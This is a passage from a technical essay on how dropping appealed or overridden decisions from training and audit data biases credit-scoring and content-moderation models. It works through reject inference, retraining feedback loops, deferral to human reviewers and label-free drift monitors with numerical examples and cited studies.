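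3. A more powerful model, built from many decision trees, trains on the accepted and newly labelled applicants together.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model's estimated performance stops improving.

They then compared the methods on the random group. The right-hand column shows the default rate among the applicants each model would accept, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | AUROC | Default rate |
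|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Heckman model in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Extrapolation with a cut-off | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Adapted self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method prevented about 18 defaults per 1,000 loans, and most others made little difference or did harm. In a simulation where the researchers knew every outcome, self-learning recovered only about a quarter of what the lender had lost by training on accepted applicants.

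The second proposal from Kozodoi and colleagues, Bayesian evaluation, changes only how the model is tested. For each refused applicant, the lender takes a default probability from an existing scorecard and draws a random label with that probability, so someone with a 70% chance of defaulting is labelled a defaulter in about 70% of the draws. The lender then measures the model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, repeats the draws many times and averages the results. The typical error in the estimated AUROC fell from 0.123 to 0.011, and in the estimated default rate from 3.6 to 1.3 percentage points.

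The researchers also estimated what each correction might earn, assuming an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. Self-learning, which corrects the training data, earned an extra $2.97 per loan. Bayesian evaluation, which corrects the test, earned an extra $29.27 because it helped the lender choose how many applicants to accept. The paper calls this a profit improvement of about eight percent, but $29.27 is eight percent of the amount lent. Under the same assumptions, a lender with a default rate of 23.9% would make only about $12 per loan, so the gain would be more than twice its profit. The paper also puts the largest gain from evaluation at 5.67 percentage points of the amount lent, or about $21 per loan, which is inconsistent with the $29.27. Either figure is far larger than the gain from self-learning.

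An accurate test also matters for choosing between models. In an earlier paper, *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained models with different settings and ranked them twice, by AUROC on accepted applicants and by AUROC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, so choosing the top model on accepted applicants would have been little better than choosing at random.

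Newer work has not settled the argument over training. *Reject Inference*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that some researchers still attribute any benefit to chance, while others report moderate gains. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (Ribeiro and Raimundo, 2025) proposes labelling the refused applicants closest to the accepted ones. Monedo's filter would have removed some of these refused applicants.

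### Overrides and reconsidered refusals

In lending, the nearest match to a contested case is an *override*, where staff decide against the scorecard's recommendation. For example, a refused applicant might send payslips and ask the lender to reconsider, and an employee might then approve the loan. The lender will eventually learn whether the applicant repays.

Scorecard developers often leave such loans out of the training data. Naeem Siddiqi's textbook *Credit Risk Scorecards* advises against building a model on accounts that staff decided on grounds other than the score. This resembles diversion, but bank regulators still expect lenders to use the excluded cases to judge the model. In 2011 guidance on model risk, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told US banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. They said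 that frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, were often a sign that the model needed revision. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation similarly requires banks that use their own rating models for capital calculations to analyse how overridden exposures perform.

Heckman's method is also most likely to help when staff override the scorecard. Banasik and Crook work through the possible cases. If a lender always follows its scorecard and the analyst knows the rule, acceptance has no unexplained part that could be correlated with default. If staff override the scorecard because of unrecorded information that also predicts repayment, the correlation exists and the method can use it. If the lender records that information, such as payslips, and includes it in the new model, an ordinary model is enough without the correction.

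In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the Heckman model performed badly when staff overrode few decisions, and it outperformed self-learning only when they overrode more than about 20%. The researchers thought an override rate that high was implausible at a highly automated lender but realistic at some banks.

Applicants approved on reconsideration are a poor substitute for those who remain refused, because they chose to ask and then persuaded an employee. They may well resemble the 167 accepted applicants above, whom the weighting model rated as risky but who repaid far more often than the people they represented. A lender that used approved reconsiderations to estimate the default rate of all refused applicants would probably get a figure that was much too low.

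### Where contested cases differ

An organisation that keeps the reviewers' verdicts on contested cases has answers for those cases, whereas a lender has to guess how refused applicants would have repaid. Checking uncontested cases is also cheaper than in lending. A platform that re-reviews removed posts at random pays only for the reviewers' time, but the only direct way for a lender to learn how refused applicants repay is to lend to them. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 random loans went bad. A lender may need fewer random loans than that, since Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to show how serious the bias was in their simulated lender.

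Contested cases are also a smaller and more scattered part of the data than rejected applicants are. The strictest lender above had no outcomes for 80% of applicants, all of them at the risky end. The invented platform diverts 9.5% of its removals, and at every score it keeps many more removals than it loses, so its next model would rarely make predictions about a kind of post absent from the training data.

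But the platform knows much less than a lender about how cases were filtered out of its data. A lender chose its own acceptance rule and can often reconstruct it from the application forms, whereas authors decide whether to appeal partly from knowledge the platform lacks. This weakens the evaluation method that worked so well at Monedo, where refused applicants had worse scores than accepted ones, so the scores reflected some of the difference between the groups. Suppose instead that the platform's scores give every removal the same 10% chance of being wrong. Using those scores to estimate how many of the 9,500 contested removals were mistakes would add 950, when the actual number is 5,000. The estimated error rate would rise from 5.5% to only 6.0%, while the true rate is 10%.

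The platform may be better off than a lender in one respect. Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection on the outcome with a *shadow variable* (unrelated to shadow scoring), a characteristic that predicts the outcome but has no effect on whether the outcome is missing once the outcome and the other characteristics are known. Bücker (2026) proves in *The price of a weak shadow variable* that a lender's own data cannot contain a useful shadow variable if the lender's scorecard makes the best possible use of the recorded characteristics, because anything that helps the scorecard predict default also affects who gets a loan.

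Bücker re-examined an analysis of 9,780 applications to a German bank. Its shadow variable was the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address, which barely predicted default. The analysis had estimated that the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for an applicant who would repay than for an otherwise identical one who would not. Bücker's recalculated range for this figure was 1.6 to about 630,000.

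The model's score could serve as a shadow variable for the platform, because authors do not see it. Take the earlier example in which half of the removals scored close to the threshold and half scored high. In the first half, uncontested mistakes made up 8% of removals and uncontested correct decisions 79.8%. In the second half, the figures were 2% and 91.2%. Let u<sub>1</sub> be the share of mistakes that go uncontested and u<sub>0</sub> the share of correct removals that do. Dividing by these shares gives all the mistakes and all the correct removals, which must add up to 100% in each half:

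8 / u<sub>1</sub> + 79.8 / u<sub>0</sub> = 100

2 / u<sub>1</sub> + 91.2 / u<sub>0</sub> = 100

The only solution is u<sub>1</sub> = 50% and u<sub>0</sub> = 95%, which gives error rates of 16% and 4%, or 10% overall. The platform can calculate these rates without any verdicts on contested removals, using only the number of contested removals in each half and an audit of the uncontested ones.

The calculation assumes that people whose posts were correctly removed appeal equally often in both halves. That is doubtful, because someone whose post only just broke the rules may feel more wronged than someone whose post was plainly abusive. If people appealed 8% of the correct removals close to the threshold and 2% of the high-scoring ones, the same method would give an error rate of 14%.

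## What does a model learn when it is retrained without the contested cases?

At the British lender that accepted almost everyone, a model trained only on the applicants the lender would normally have accepted ranked people nearly as well as one trained on all applicants. Retraining without contested cases can do more damage, because people contest decisions based partly on information the model doesn't have.

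If 100 removed posts look alike to a model and 60 of them break the rules, training the model on all 100 with correct labels would teach it that a post of this kind has a 60% chance of being a violation.

### When appeals depend only on what the model can see

Suppose the posts all come from a country where a consumer group helps people appeal, and authors there appeal 80% of both correct and incorrect removals. Diversion leaves 20 of the 100 posts, of which 12 on average are violations, so the share is still 60%. But the estimate is less precise, because with 20 posts chance could easily produce a figure from about 40% to 80%, compared with about 50% to 70% for 100 posts.

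A flexible model, which can estimate this country's posts separately, would therefore be noisier but not systematically wrong. A rigid model that fits every country with the same few parameters could do worse, because those parameters would mostly suit the countries with more data. If every author in the country appealed, even a flexible model would have to extrapolate from other countries' posts.

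### When authors appeal wrongful removals more often

Suppose half of the 40 authors with harmless posts appeal, and so do 5% of the 60 who broke the rules. The platform then receives 20 appeals against wrongful removals and 3 against correct ones. What the next model learns depends on which posts the platform keeps in the training data and how it labels them.

| Training data | Posts | Labelled as violations | Probability the model learns |
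|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, correctly labelled | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Uncontested posts, correctly labelled | 77 | 57 | 74% |
| Uncontested posts, all assumed to be violations | 77 | 77 | 100% |
| All posts, with correct verdicts on appeals and the rest assumed to be violations | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Appealed posts only, correctly labelled | 23 | 3 | 13% |

Better labelling cannot fix the 74%, because every label behind it is already correct. A more powerful model would not help either, because it could not distinguish the 20 missing harmless posts from the violations that stayed in the training data.

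Suppose the platform removes any post with an estimated chance of violation above 70%. The old model must have overestimated that chance for these posts, or the platform would have left them up. Retraining on complete data would correct the estimate to 60%, and the removals would stop. If the contested cases are left out, the new estimate is 74%, so the platform removes the next 100 posts of this kind, including 40 harmless ones.

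Diversion also affects other kinds of removed posts. With the same appeal rates, it multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so a learned probability of 70% corresponds to a true probability of about 55%. The platform's threshold is meant to allow at most 30 harmless posts among every 100 it removes of any one kind, but the platform would keep removing kinds of posts in which almost 45 out of 100 are harmless.

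This distortion arises only among posts the platform already removes, because people don't appeal when their posts stay up. But models generalise, so an inflated estimate for one kind of post can also raise the scores of similar posts that the old model left up.

### Silence treated as agreement

Experts must re-review uncontested posts to label them correctly. It is easier to assume that an author who did not appeal had no grounds to, and this assumption produces the table's 100% and 80%. Keeping the verdicts on appeals reduces the error but leaves the estimate at 80%, because the 20 wronged authors who did not appeal still count as rule-breakers.

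In *SURF* (2020), Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues at the bank J.P. Morgan tested this assumption with simulated users who could correct a classifier's labels. The classifier mislabelled 25% of 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Each image went to five users, each of whom gave a wrong answer 25% of the time. Some users were also "busy", meaning they left the classifier's label unchanged without checking it.

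When no users were busy, a majority vote recovered the correct digit for 98.6% of images. When users were busy 30% of the time and the vote counted their silence as agreement, accuracy fell to 88%. The researchers' method, SURF, estimates how often each user is busy. Someone who leaves a label unchanged when the other evidence suggests it is wrong was probably not checking. SURF still recovered 98.5% of the digits at the same 30% rate.

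SURF failed when users were much less reliable than the classifier. With 15 users per image who were wrong 75% of the time, it recovered only 58% of the digits, although the classifier alone got 75% right. SURF would also be hard to apply to appeals because it relies on several people checking the same items, and a removed post usually has one author. In addition, the simulated users skipped items at random, whereas an author's decision to appeal depends partly on whether the removal was wrong.

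*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) proves that retraining a classifier on its own predictions can improve it when the original labels contain random errors, and that the benefit grows as the share of wrong labels approaches half. A model can average out random errors, so its predictions may be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Averaging does not correct the errors on the 40 harmless posts, because the model cannot distinguish them from the 60 violations. It gives all 100 the same label, and retraining on those labels reproduces the mistake.

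### The loop over several rounds

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses the term *ML model feedback loop* for cases where a model's decisions change the data later used to train or validate it. If every case enters the data regardless of the decision, there is no such loop.

Chance can start one. Suppose the platform's first training set contains 20 expert-labelled posts of the kind above, and 15 of them happen to be violations. A sample of 20 would include at least 15 violations about one time in eight. The model learns that such posts have a 75% probability of being violations, so the platform removes them. In each round another 100 arrive, 60 of them violations, and the platform adds the resulting data to the training set and retrains the model.

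| Data added in each round | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All posts, correctly labelled | 75% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Uncontested posts, correctly labelled | 75% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Uncontested posts, all assumed to be violations | 75% | 95% | 97% | 98% |
| Appealed posts only, correctly labelled | 75% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

With complete data, the platform wrongly removes 40 posts in the first round and then stops. With correctly labelled uncontested posts, the estimate doesn't get worse, but it never falls below the threshold, so the platform wrongly removes 40 more posts every round.

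If the platform assumes that uncontested posts are violations, the model becomes more confident with each round of retraining, which makes the mistake harder to find. Raising the threshold to 80% would spare posts with an estimate of 74%, but not those with an estimate of 98%. A team that sends only borderline scores to reviewers would also miss the posts at 98%.

Training on appeals alone produces the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. The estimate drops to 42%, so the platform leaves the posts up and the appeals stop. With no new data, the estimate stays at 42%, although the true figure is 60%. The error is harmless in this example because 60% is also below the threshold. For a kind of post with a true probability of 90%, the same kind of error could leave many violations online.

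A difference of two labels in the first training set can permanently decide whether the platform removes this kind of post. If 13 of the original 20 posts had been violations instead of 15, the first estimate would have been 65% and the platform would have left the posts up. Nobody would have appealed, and expert labels on all the posts would have moved the estimate towards 60%.

A lower appeal rate can break the loop when the labels are correct. If only 35% of wronged authors appealed, 69% of the uncontested posts would be violations, just below the threshold. But if the platform keeps the verdicts on appeals and counts uncontested posts as violations, the same fall in appeals raises the estimate from 80% to 86%.

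### Retraining a lender's model on accepted applicants

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted applicants can end with a model arbitrarily far from the right one. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when applicants change their finances in response to a lender's scoring rule. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining can settle on a stable model, meaning one that further retraining would not change, but that work assumed the lender learns every applicant's outcome.

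The proof uses a very simple lender. Applicants are of two types, coded x = −1 and x = 1, and 90% are of the first type. Everyone would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and some maximum B, and estimates the chance of repayment as

1 / (1 + e<sup>−θx</sup>)

The lender accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%. Raising θ increases the estimate for x = 1 and lowers it for x = −1. With data on everyone, the best fit is θ = 0, which gives both types an estimate of 50%, so the lender accepts everyone.

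If θ starts even slightly above 0, the lender refuses the 90% of applicants with x = −1. It then has outcomes only for applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum and keeps it there. If B is 5, the model predicts that each refused applicant has a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay. The two values of θ are at opposite ends of the permitted range, which can be made as wide as one likes by increasing B.

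No applicant in this example reacts to the model, and acceptance depends only on a feature the model can see. The damage occurs because the model is rigid and has no data on one group. A model with a separate estimate for each type would also have no evidence about refused applicants, but its estimate for them would not fall just because accepted applicants repaid. The proof therefore shows how bad the result can be, while the British lender's small loss is a better guide to what is typical.

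Valdrighi and colleagues' alternative is to retrain for the worst case. For each refused applicant, the lender sets a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the chance of repayment. It then calculates the expected loss, the penalty for an inaccurate prediction, at both limits:

(1 − c) × loss if the applicant defaults + c × loss if the applicant repays, for c = l and c = u

Training uses the ordinary loss for accepted applicants and a smooth approximation of the larger result for refused ones. Limits of 0% and 100% on the repayment rate are always valid but very wide. To narrow them, the lender assumes that similar applicants repay at similar rates. If accepted applicants with one profile repay 55% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between profiles, then refused applicants one unit away repay between 40% and 70% of the time.

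The method limits how far the lender's model can end up from the stable model, but it does not guarantee convergence. Let κ be the largest gap in any round between the models produced by worst-case retraining and by retraining with every outcome known. Let η, which must be below 1, be the factor by which retraining with every outcome known shrinks distances between models each round. The eventual distance from the stable model is then at most κ/(1 − η).

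The researchers tested the method in a simulation based on US credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of retraining. Applicants' credit scores rose or fell in response to the lender's model, and training penalised the model for differences between the average scores it gave Black and white applicants. The method's limits for refused applicants narrowed to about 16% and 24% on average.

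| Assumed maximum change in repayment per unit | Distance from the stable model | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075, half the true value | 0.159 | 0.336 |
| 0.15, the true value | 0.212 | 0.336 |
| 0.225, 50% too high | 0.282 | 0.336 |
| 0.287, estimated from 2,000 random approvals | 0.363 | 0.337 |

All four versions ended closer to the stable model than any rival method, including retraining only on accepted applicants. Adding data from the previous two rounds barely helped the accepted-only method, because those rounds had excluded similar people. The lowest assumed value gave the smallest distance, but it loses the theoretical guarantee because some of the limits may be wrong at that value. Distance can also exaggerate the practical difference between methods. When credit scores responded more strongly to the model, one rival method matched the loss of a lender that knew every outcome,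 even though it ended farther from the stable model.

The narrowed limits would need a further change to work for contested cases. They start from the repayment rate of accepted applicants with a given profile, which is accurate only if acceptance depends on nothing outside the profile. For the 100 posts, the equivalent starting point would be the misleading 74%. Manski's bounds, which allow for any verdicts on the 23 appealed posts, are valid but wide, ranging from 57% to 80%. The 70% threshold falls within that range, so without the verdicts the platform cannot tell whether to remove these posts.

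### When human review adds data

Sending a case to a human removes it from the training data only if the human's decision is never added as a label. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a platform where human review is the only source of labels. It cites a 2022 statement by Meta that the company uses every reviewer decision "to train our technology".

In their model, the AI is given only a post's type, such as text or video, while a reviewer can see whether each post is harmful. The platform decides whether to leave each post up, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post to review next. The reviewer's verdict can overturn the original decision, and it also enters the training data.

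If the platform already knew how often each type of post was harmful, it would only have to weigh two effects of a review. A review can correct a wrong automatic decision that would otherwise stand for as long as the post attracts views, but it makes other posts wait longer. When the platform does not know how harmful a type is, a common approach is to assume the largest plausible benefit from reviewing it. That should lead to reviews of unfamiliar types, which would then correct the assumption.

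Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail. In their example, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but text posts attract views for much longer. Reviewing a text post therefore always appears more valuable, and the queue of text posts is always longer than the queue of videos, so reviewers almost certainly never reach a video. With no labels for videos, the platform leaves them all up. It would have learned to remove videos automatically after a few reviews, but under the rule, a review's value depends only on its effect on the post being reviewed.

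Their solution is *label-driven admission*, which sends some posts to reviewers mainly to learn from the verdicts. A harmful post counts as +1 and a harmless one as −1. For each type, the platform calculates a range for the average:

average of reviewed posts ± σ√(8 ln t / n)

Here n is the number of reviewed posts of that type, t is the number of time periods so far, and σ is a known limit on how much harmfulness varies. If the range extends beyond a small margin on both sides of zero, it is not yet clear whether the platform should keep or remove that type. The platform then puts the next post of that type in a separate queue, which reviewers always handle first. That queue holds only one post at a time, so reviews done for learning cannot use up all of the reviewers' time.

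In a simulation of 100,000 periods, the optimistic rule reviewed no videos, while the label-driven rule soon showed that most videos were harmful. About 90 reviewed videos would be enough, according to the formula.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a system that either gives a language model's answer to the user or sends the question to an expert. The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert reviews it. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence, but experts happen to approve its first five answers at that level. If the system uses the resulting 100% as its accuracy estimate, it will stop sending those questions to experts and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate.

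Saketos and colleagues instead use a cautious lower limit on the model's accuracy. In a test of 50,000 questions, the limit would be about 7% after five correct answers out of five. The system therefore keeps consulting experts until it has much more evidence, unless the queue is too long.

A platform that got all its labels from appeals would have a similar gap, since it would have no labels for the posts it leaves up. Lykouris and Weng's platform also selects posts for review by type, so reviewed and unreviewed posts of the same type are equally likely to be harmful. This is not true of appealed and unappealed posts.

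### Reviewers' verdicts as training labels

Verdicts on appeals can correct the next model only if the platform combines them with the uncontested cases in the right proportions. Suppose the platform removes 1,000 posts of the kind above, receives 230 appeals and has experts re-review a random tenth of the other 770. The appeals contain 30 violations and the 77 re-reviewed posts contain 57. Pooling them without adjustment gives 87 violations in 307 posts, or 28%. Counting each re-reviewed post ten times, because it represents ten uncontested posts, gives 600 violations in 1,000 posts, which is the correct 60%.

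Reviewers' verdicts are worth keeping even when some are wrong. In the original group of 100, suppose reviewers decide 10% of the appeals wrongly. If the uncontested posts are labeled correctly, the model would then learn a probability of about 62%, much closer to the true 60% than the 74% it learns without the appeals. If reviewers restored every harmless post but also some violations, the estimate would fall slightly below 60%. It would reach 70% only if reviewers rejected half of the deserving appeals and upheld all the correct removals.

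Errors concentrated in one group are more serious. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) studies systems in which the same people decide difficult cases and supply the training labels. In its theoretical example, each reviewer is always right about one group and right half the time about the other. If 80% of reviewers are biased against the same group, and the system picks one reviewer at random for each case, accuracy is 60% for that group and 90% for the other.

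Keswani and colleagues prove that retraining on these reviewers' decisions does not reduce the gap. They propose using what the organisation already knows about reviewers, such as their background or expertise, to match them with suitable cases from the start. A platform could similarly send appeals to reviewers who speak the author's language before it trains on the verdicts.

The mix of cases in a queue may also affect the verdicts. In the laboratory study *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, Roegiest and Cormack had people judge whether documents were relevant to a topic. People judged 54% of the documents relevant when the surrounding documents had been chosen at random or because a classifier was unsure about them, but only 42% of the same documents when the surrounding ones were those most likely to be relevant. An appeals queue contains far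 more harmless posts than a random sample of removals does, so reviewers might judge the same post differently in the two settings. The study did not involve appeals, and it is unclear whether an appeals queue would make reviewers more or less likely to judge a post harmful.

New evidence on appeal creates another mismatch. If appeal reviewers consider payslips but auditors see only the original application, the training data will contain two standards for a wrong refusal. Some uncontested refusals will count as correct only because nobody asked those applicants for their payslips. Similarly, if appeal reviewers are more lenient than auditors, the next model will be more lenient mainly towards the kinds of people who appeal.

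An appeal is also not a reliable label on its own, because some users, as Lockhart and colleagues note, submit false corrections in protest against automation. *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) describes a document classifier that became more accurate in later rounds by learning which users are unreliable and ignoring their feedback. But a model that is consistently wrong about one group could mistake that group's valid corrections for unreliable feedback. Independently reviewing at least some of the corrections would guard against this.

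Wikipedia's developers dealt with several of these problems in ORES, a machine learning service that scored edits to help volunteers find damaging ones. In a 2016 discussion on the developers' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator (*Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models*), one participant recalled a colleague's warning that volunteers' decisions were not directly suitable for retraining because the scores had influenced them. The colleague still wanted to store false positives, which helped the team notice trends and decide what to improve next.

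Another Wikipedia system, ClueBot NG, automatically reverts vandalism. In Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), its developers reported a false positive rate of 0.25%. They calculated the rate from randomly chosen edits that people had checked, and said that the number of errors users reported did not affect it.

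## Can drift be detected after the contested cases have left the data?

A measured error rate that is too low can still reveal deterioration if it is always too low by about the same factor. Suppose the platform's monitoring team measures an error rate of 5.5% for adverse decisions when the true rate is 10%. If the true rate rises to 15% and people contest decisions as often as before, the team will measure 8.5%. That is still too low, but the team can tell that something has changed. This stops working when people also change how often they contest decisions.

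### Two families of drift monitor

Some monitors track errors. They compare the model's decisions with correct answers and raise an alarm when the error rate has risen too far. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a version with a statistical guarantee. The team first calculates an upper limit U on the model's normal error rate. After deployment, it keeps calculating a lower limit L on the average error rate so far, and the alarm goes off when

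L > U + tolerance

The limits account for repeated checking, so the team can cap the chance of ever raising a false alarm at, say, 5%. But detection is slow because the limits apply to the average error rate since deployment. If the error rate is 5.5% for ten months and then jumps to 8.5%, that average takes another five months to rise by one percentage point, even with unlimited labels.

Zhang and colleagues also reduce the number of expert labels this requires. A second model supplies provisional answers for many cases, and experts label a few. Suppose the provisional answers put the error rate at 4% across 10,000 removals. On another 500 removals, they put it at 3.6%, but experts find 5.2%. Adding the 1.6-point difference to the 4% gives an estimate of 5.6%. This estimate is right on average no matter how poor the second model is, provided that both sets of cases come from the same population.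 If neither set contains contested cases, the result is an estimate of the residual error rate.

The other family needs no correct answers. These monitors compare recent inputs or scores with those from a reference period. A common measure in finance is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bands and compares the share in each band now (p) with its share in the reference period (q):

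PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Many firms treat a population stability index (PSI) above 0.2 as a sign of drift, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). If half of all removals used to score close to the threshold and 72% now do, the PSI is 0.21. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, explains that teams use such measures as stand-ins because correct answers are often unavailable while a model is running.

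### When people change how often they contest

In the next table, people contest 5% of correct decisions throughout, and the measured rate covers only uncontested decisions.

| | True error rate | Share of wrong decisions contested | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| More errors, same contest rates | 15% | 50% | 8.5% |
| More errors, more appeals | 15% | 70% | 5.3% |
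| Same errors, appeal form harder to find | 10% | 20% | 8.6% |

In the third row, the model makes 15,000 mistakes instead of 10,000, and press coverage leads people to contest 10,500 of them. That leaves 4,500 mistakes among 85,250 uncontested decisions, or 5.3%, so the team sees a slightly lower error rate even though mistakes rose by half that month.

In the fourth row, the model has not changed, but a redesign of the app has made the appeal form harder to find. People contest only 2,000 of the 10,000 mistakes, so 8,000 remain among 93,500 decisions. The measured rate of 8.6% is a false alarm, but it is almost identical to the 8.5% that a real rise to 15% would produce, so someone with only the monitoring data could not tell the two months apart.

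By the earlier formula, the measured odds of a mistake are the true odds multiplied by (1 − a<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − a<sub>0</sub>), so the monitor can track change only while that ratio stays roughly constant. A statistical guarantee against false alarms doesn't help here, because it covers only the cases that supplied the labels, and the residual error rate really did rise in the fourth row.

The measured error rate also depends on how old the decisions are when they are audited. On the day of the removals, nobody has appealed yet, so an audit would find the true error rate of 10%. Once half of the eventual appeals have arrived and been diverted, an audit of the remaining removals would find 7.9%, and after the last appeal it would find 5.5%. If a team audited January's and June's removals together in early July, it would see a higher error rate for June even if nothing had changed. To make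 the months comparable, the team has to audit each month's decisions at the same age.

### What label-free monitors miss

Label-free monitors don't use the reviewers' verdicts, so diversion need not affect them. The model scores a post before its author appeals, so the platform can keep the post and its score in the monitoring data even if it loses the verdict.

If diverting contested cases also removes their inputs from the monitoring data, a change in who appeals can look like input drift. Suppose 20% of the posts a model takes down come from one country, and a campaign there leads 80% of the affected users to appeal while nobody elsewhere does. The country's share of the remaining data falls from 20% to just under 5%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.25. That is enough for an alarm, although the model is receiving the same posts as before. *The Window Dilemma*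 (2026) similarly argues that a drift detector's alarm shows at most that the selected cases look different, and that checking whether the correct answers have changed is often infeasible.

More fundamentally, label-free monitors cannot detect pure concept drift, in which the correct decisions change but the inputs do not. Suppose a harmless phrase becomes a slur, but people use it as often as before in otherwise identical posts. The model receives the same mix of posts and gives them the same scores, so any statistic calculated from the posts and scores alone will have the same distribution as before. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states the general rule that, without labels, only drift that involves the inputs is detectable.

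In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) tested this with a survey about mental health in the technology industry. They trained a classifier to predict whether a respondent had sought treatment, and built a simulator of how the survey answers influence one another. They then weakened the link between "my mental health interferes with my work" and seeking treatment, by up to 50% over 20 steps, without changing the distribution of the inputs.

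The classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A test of the three most important inputs raised no alarm, and neither did a check on how the inputs varied together. Another monitor, which checked for changes in any of the 22 inputs, raised alerts at 14 of the 21 measurements, including two of the first five, when precision had not yet fallen noticeably. Lafrance and colleagues attribute the alerts to sampling noise, which would mean that the later ones coincided with the drop in precision only by chance.

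Solozobov ran a similar test on 1.37 million loans that the online lender Lending Club issued from 2008 to 2018, training a simple model on the 2008 loans and then flipping the recorded outcomes of up to 25% of the loans in later years without changing the applications. In all ten years, all four label-free measures gave exactly the same readings as they did without the flips. None of the measures uses the outcomes, so this result was certain in advance and illustrates the argument without adding independent evidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a companion study of 590,540 online payments, relabelled frauds as legitimate. This cut the recorded fraud rate in the last month from 3.4% to 0.2% and again had no effect on the label-free signals.

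The loan data also showed the opposite problem. With the outcomes left as they were, all four measures exceeded their alarm levels every year from 2012, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. A lender could not use these constant alarms to tell when the model had become worse.

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by measuring how much several predictive models disagree. This can reduce false alarms, but the disagreement also depends only on the inputs, so the method cannot detect pure concept drift.

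Correct labels reveal concept drift only if they arrive soon enough. Lafrance and colleagues also simulated a monitor that raised an alarm when precision fell more than five percentage points below its starting value. The first alarm came at step 6 with immediate labels and at step 10 with a one-week delay. With a one-month delay, no alarm came during the simulation, which represented about five weeks. Users in the EU have at least six months to complain about a removal, so verdicts on appeals can easily take longer than a month to arrive.

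### Appeal volume and reversal rate as signals

Without an audit, the appeals staff can see how many appeals people file and how often they succeed. Errors affect both figures, but so do many other things. Each row below makes one change to the starting point, except the third, which makes two.

| What changed | True error rate | Appeals per 100,000 decisions | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 9,500 | 53% |
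| More errors, same contest rates | 15% | 11,750 | 64% |
| More errors, more appeals from wronged authors | 15% | 14,750 | 71% |
| Appeal form harder to find for everyone | 10% | 3,800 | 53% |
| Three times as many rule-breakers appeal | 10% | 18,500 | 27% |
| Reviewers refuse half of the deserving appeals | 10% | 9,500 | 26% |
| Half of the appeals have yet to arrive | 10% | 4,750 | 53% |

The largest rise in appeals happens with no change in the model. The reversal rate can halve because more rule-breakers appeal or because reviewers become stricter, and it stays the same when a hidden appeal form discourages everyone equally. Looking at appeals and the reversal rate together helps a little, since both rise in the rows with more errors. But both would also rise if better notices led more wronged authors to appeal.

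Appeals are still worth monitoring. In the third row, where the audit of uncontested decisions showed a slight improvement, reversals more than doubled, from 5,000 to 10,500. An organisation that keeps the appeal verdicts can add these reversals to the 4,500 mistakes among uncontested decisions to get the true error rate of 15%.

A fall in reversals is harder to interpret. Agarwal and colleagues argue that it is never an improvement by itself, because a platform can reduce reversals by granting fewer appeals.

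An alarm based on appeals would have to hold several things fixed before a change could count as evidence about the model:

- the mix of decisions, including languages, policy areas and score thresholds
- who receives a notice, and what it tells them about the reasons and the right to appeal
- the effort an appeal takes
- the evidence reviewers consider and the standard they apply
- the age of the decisions when staff count the appeals

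An organisation can keep some influences on the appeal rate constant by policy. When it has to change the appeal form, it can give the new version to a random half of users, as in the Reddit experiment, and use the other half to estimate what the appeal rate would have been without the change. It cannot control press coverage or rumours, so a sudden change in appeals is better treated as a reason to audit recent decisions than as a measurement of the error rate.

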